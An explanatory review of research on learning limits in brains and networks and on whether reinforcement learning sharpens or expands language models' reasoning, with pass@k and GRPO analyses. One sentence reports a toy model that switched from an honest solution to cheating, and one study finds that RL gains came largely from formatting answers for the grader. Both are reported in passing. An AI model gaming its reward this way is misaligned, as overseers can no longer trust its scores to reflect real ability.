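These studies predict how much or how fast a network will learn. In a monkey experiment published in 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues predicted which of two kinds of change an animal could learn. They recorded about 90 signals from the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement. A computer translated the signals into cursor movements, so the monkeys could move the cursor by changing their brain activity.

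The researchers first recorded the monkeys' usual neural activity and found that about ten directions captured most of its variation. They call the subspace spanned by these directions the intrinsic manifold. Then they changed how the computer translated activity into movement. The monkeys could solve some of the new mappings with activity inside the subspace, but others required patterns outside it. NICHD, a US health research institute, reported that the monkeys easily learned the mappings that used activity inside the subspace and had more difficulty with the others.

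Later work suggests that this limits how fast monkeys learn. Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Neural Reassociation*, found that during short-term learning the monkeys kept a fixed set of activity patterns and used them for different movements. With gradual training over several days, monkeys could also learn mappings outside the subspace. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found that learning can leave a trace. When monkeys returned to a familiar mapping after learning a new one, their activity remained better suited to the new mapping than it had been before they learned it, and they were no worse at the familiar one.

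Researchers estimate the subspace rather than observing it directly. Kalaska (2019) warns in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, a review of motor cortex research, that different methods for finding such subspaces make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (Feulner and Clopath, 2021) simulated the experiment with a recurrent neural network. When each unit received an accurate error signal, the network learned both kinds of mapping equally well, with about the same amount of weight change. Mappings outside the subspace became harder to learn only when the error signals were noisy, reached only some of the units, or could change only some of the connections.

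The network then had to work out the error signals by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movement. It could learn mappings inside the subspace this way, but it learned those outside only when the mapping changed in small steps. The monkeys may therefore have difficulty because they don't know which neurons to change, rather than because they can't produce the patterns.

Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, also found larger errors for changes outside the subspace. But their learning rule adjusts only the connections that read out the network's activity, and only within the subspace it has detected. The model shows that such a rule can make learning stable and efficient. It is weaker evidence about why monkeys find changes outside the subspace difficult, because the rule was designed with that restriction.

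### A similar test for artificial networks

A comparable experiment on an artificial network would have to predict what the network can learn before training it. One could do this as follows:

1. Train a network with a fixed final layer, so that only the earlier layers can adapt. Record the activations that feed into the final layer and find the few directions that capture most of their variation.
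2. Create new final layers. Some should need only new combinations of these directions, and others should need activations outside them.
3. Match the two groups so that they cause the same initial error and need equally large changes in the activations.
4. Write down which ones the network should learn within a fixed number of steps.
5. Train a copy of the network with each new final layer, tuning the learning rate separately for both groups.
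6. Repeat the training with fresh networks and with networks trained from other seeds.

The last step matters because some final layers may be harder for any network to learn. If a fresh network also learns them slowly, the difficulty doesn't come from earlier training. Networks trained from other seeds usually represent the same information along different directions, so if the measured subspace limits learning, it should be a better predictor of what its own network can learn than of what the others can.

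Feulner and Clopath's simulation suggests that ordinary gradient descent might show little difference between the two groups, because it calculates precisely how each weight affects the error. The limit may appear only when the training signal is weaker. The experiment should therefore also vary the noise in the gradients and the share of weights that can change. It should also include reinforcement learning, where the network may receive only a single score for a long output.

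## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely. The trained model may only do more often what the base model could already do occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Or it may solve problems the base model could not, which they call expansion. If training only sharpens, a developer could discover most of the trained model's abilities before training it, by testing the base model enough times.

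### Counting successes over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish sharpening from expansion, so researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training might therefore raise its first-attempt accuracy to 60% without giving it a new ability.

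In practice p is unknown. Researchers collect n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain at least one correct response:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct response out of ten, half of all sets of five include it, so pass@5 is 0.5.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt, and training raises this to 60% for half the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 30%. But the base model is ahead from seven attempts onward, and as k grows its pass@k approaches 100%, while the trained model's never exceeds 50%.

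### Why learning stalls on problems the model never solves

Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then gives each attempt the weight

(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

With one success in 16 attempts, the success gets a weight of about 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

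*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts at a problem contains both successes and failures as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the success rate. For groups of 16, the chance is 28% when p is 2%. When p is 1 in 100,000, only about one group in 6,000 contains both, so a typical run would include no successes on that problem. The model could still improve on it indirectly, because training on other problems changes the same weights.

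Reinforcement learning can also do harm indirectly. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces falling pass@k to problems that the base model solves so rarely that training groups don't reliably include a success. Ordinary training lost many of these rare solutions, but keeping the model's probabilities close to the base model's on such problems preserved them.

### The case for sharpening

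Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more math problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, often solved problems that their base models couldn't.

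Sharpening can also be tested without training. If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely responses more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each whole response to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If one response has a probability of 40% and three others have 20% each, this raises the first to 84%. A language model has far too many possible responses to do this exactly, so the method repeatedly rewrites the response from a random point onward and uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep each rewrite. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

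On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature, which favors likely tokens one at a time, gave 69.0%. Power sampling also beat reinforcement learning on programming problems, which weren't part of the training. The widest margin there was on a model whose programming score had dropped from 21.3% to 13.4% after reinforcement learning, which widened the gap.

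The method did worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a high school mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for reinforcement learning. This counts against the simplest version of sharpening, but the method may not have come close to the sharpened distribution it was meant to sample from, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

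### Better reasoning or better formatting?

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues looked for new features in a model's activations. Separately trained sparse autoencoders don't share a list of features, so the researchers trained one per layer on activations pooled from the starting model and all its reinforcement learning checkpoints, then froze it. This kept each feature's direction fixed, so they could track its average strength across checkpoints.

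The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through some post-training. During 600 steps of reinforcement learning on math, its features changed gradually. Most of the change was in about ten features, and the change was largest near the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, formula markers and breaks between steps. Those that grew weaker responded more to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units.

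The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker, so the researchers graded responses with and without that requirement:

| Model | Correct and correctly marked | Correct in any format | Used the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After 600 steps of reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

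Most of the measured gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them. Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations, without training, had the same effect. (The abstract says this recovered about 80% of the gain, but these figures put it above 100%.)

Longer training did improve the reasoning. The early plateau was due to a falling learning rate. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the model got 40.8% of answers right, regardless of format, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. Du and colleagues also found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. But forcing them to be active in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that comparison. Adding a fixed direction could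 restore the formatting but not the arithmetic.

The best-known result from this study concerns 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. This was an easy test for the sharpening view to pass, because the base model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5%. They had counted as unsolved because its single most likely response was wrong. The result is also compatible with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems.

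Putting worked examples in the prompt raised a model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8% without further training, almost matching the 76.0% reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the examples produced only about a third of the gain that reinforcement learning did.

The frozen dictionary could have missed new features, because it left about half the variation in the activations unexplained. The researchers found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but their tests of what those features cause were inconclusive at these sizes.

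### The case for expansion

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training first sharpens what the base model already does and later expands what it can do. At first, a common method that often works becomes more likely faster than a rare method that works better. Once the common method dominates, its reward is close to the average, so only the better method still earns more than average and keeps becoming more likely. The same reasoning applies to Geodesic's toy model, which learned the honest solution before it switched to cheating.

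On this account, studies that stop after a few hundred steps cover only the first stage. But the second stage requires the model to use the better method occasionally. If each response has a 0.1% chance of using it, the method appears in about one of every 63 groups of 16 responses, and a much rarer method might never appear.

Yao and colleagues recommend learning only from attempts that scored below their group's average. This makes failed attempts less likely without concentrating the model on the successes it already has. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 46.7% within 256 attempts both before and after ordinary GRPO. When trained only on the below-average attempts, it solved 66.7%, which is six more problems.

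Ordinary training can also make some new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable.

A curriculum can make a hard problem easy enough for a model to learn from. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If we give it the first four steps, it succeeds 10% of the time, and 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Once it has mastered the last step, we can give it only the first three steps and train again. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) applies this method, called backward chaining, to 128 problems that the model couldn't solve. Pass@k on AIME rose at every k up to 256,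 and average scores on nine tests at least matched those from ordinary training on 2,000 problems.

Cai and colleagues used a different curriculum in June 2026. In each of three rounds, they:

1. sampled the model up to 256 times per problem to find out which problems it solved easily, rarely or never;
2. fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of its ability;
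3. ran reinforcement learning on a suitable range of difficulties.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

This doesn't show that reinforcement learning expands abilities by itself, because the teacher supplied solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher can expand a model's abilities. The experiment lacked a control model that received the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on all three tests, on two of them by more than the curriculum did.

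Some of the starting scores were also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while in Zhang and colleagues' tests Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68.3% of the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. A test setting, such as a limit on response length, may have held the starting models back. If so, the curriculum could have helped partly by teaching them to cope with that setting.

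### A few decisions the base model would not make

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested which of a trained model's tokens produce its gain in accuracy. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its trained version at each token, using the trained model's top-ranked token where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. This increase is 90.5% of the gain from training.

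The first of these tokens was always "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Other simple imitations failed. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed points lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Starting with the same opening and then using the base model's first choice wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7% accuracy. So most of the benefit after the opening depended on which token the trained model chose and when.

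The combination also solved more problems at large k than either model alone. The table compares this result with the pass@k curves from two of the studies that support expansion.

| Model and test | Method | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
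| | Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 (Yao and colleagues) | Base model | 6.4% | 23.6% | 32.5% | 46.7% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 9.2% | 26.4% | 33.9% | 46.7% |
| | Negative-only version | 9.5% | 28.7% | 41.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 (Cai and colleagues) | Starting model | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 3.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
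| | Curriculum | 6.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |

In all three cases, ordinary reinforcement learning improves the first attempt but only matches the base model at k = 256, while the modified method scores higher than both. On one year's AIME, a difference of 10 points is only three problems. The advantage of Zhang and colleagues' method over ordinary reinforcement learning is statistically significant, but its advantage over the base model falls just short of statistical significance.

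They don't claim to have found solutions unavailable to the base model. A token the base model ranks second may still have a 30% probability. But the result shows that pass@k can understate what a trained model has learned, because the model loses variety as it gains useful choices. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the base model had 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model had 3.2.

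Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suggest why studies disagree in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@k fell in this network but not in one that started from random weights. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. They argue that language models lose more than they gain in areas they already know well, such as math, and gain more in unfamiliar ones. The digit test is only loosely comparable, though. With ten possible answers, a network that guesses at random has a high pass@k, so a fall may only mean that the network guesses less.

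### Is k large enough, and can the model guess?

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that such a run shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. Scores were also still rising with more attempts. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-weight base model went from 52.5% at 128 attempts to 61.6% at 256.

This complicates studies that count newly solved problems. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and another 256 attempts without any training would then have a 40% chance of solving it. Cai and colleagues report that their curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed. Luck explains some of these, but luck alone would also cause the models to fail about as many problems that the starting models had solved,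 and the paper's totals imply only 38 of those. The counts for individual models don't all match the paper's percentages, although the overall total is close. The fairest control would be a second set of 256 attempts by the starting model.

Guessing can also raise pass@k when k is large. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, usually with ten options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 81% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a pass@16 of 78.1% on this test and a pass@256 of 100%. After GRPO, its pass@256 was 90.6%, which may only mean that its answers no longer covered every option. *INFUSER* (2026), which tests a self-training method, leaves out pure multiple-choice tests because of this problem. Its trained model stayed ahead of the base model on four math tests up to k = 128, but fell behind from about k = 4 on a test of general reasoning.

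AIME is harder to guess, but its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would still solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Guessing favors models with more varied answers, and Zhang and colleagues' base model gave 9.4 different answers per 16 responses, compared with 8.0 for the trained one. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends values of k between 2 and 32. These smaller values limit guessing, but they also miss the rare solutions that the debate is about.

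Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to check whether it had guessed the correct answers. They found at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard GSM8K problems it had solved, and for 5 of the 6 hard AIME problems. They also tested programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, and again found that the base models caught up with the models trained by reinforcement learning. Guessing therefore can't explain their whole result, although the AIME sample is very small.

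Checking a model's reasoning automatically is difficult. One proposed measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts a correct answer only if a language model also approves the reasoning behind it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested this measure by inserting errors into correct solutions. The approval rate barely changed, so the measure does little to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses.

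### Does a tiny probability count as an ability?

A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If any probability above zero counts as an ability, training could never create a new one, and the sharpening view would be true by definition.

Small changes in preference can add up to a large practical difference. Suppose a solution depends on 20 decisions, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Every decision was well within the base model's abilities, but at 6,000 tokens per attempt, it would have to generate about six billion tokens to find one complete solution.

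A useful definition of expansion therefore has to specify the number of attempts allowed, k. Yao and colleagues suggest counting a change as expansion when the chance of a correct response rises above 1/k. By this standard, going from one in a million to 36% is expansion for someone who can make 256 attempts and sharpening for someone who can make ten million. The definition also has to account for whether correct answers can be recognized. An ability that works once in 1,000 attempts is available to anyone willing to make that many if they have an automatic checker, but is hard to use otherwise.

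The sampling settings also matter. Yue and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step. A solution that needs a token outside that set can therefore never be sampled, however large k is.

The largest model in these comparisons had 32 billion weights, and most had between 1.5 and 8 billion. Many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The results don't settle the question for the leading laboratories' models, because outsiders can't test the base versions. A laboratory could test its own models by giving the base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning new problems whose answers are hard to guess. Sampling the base model twice would show how much of the difference is due to chance.
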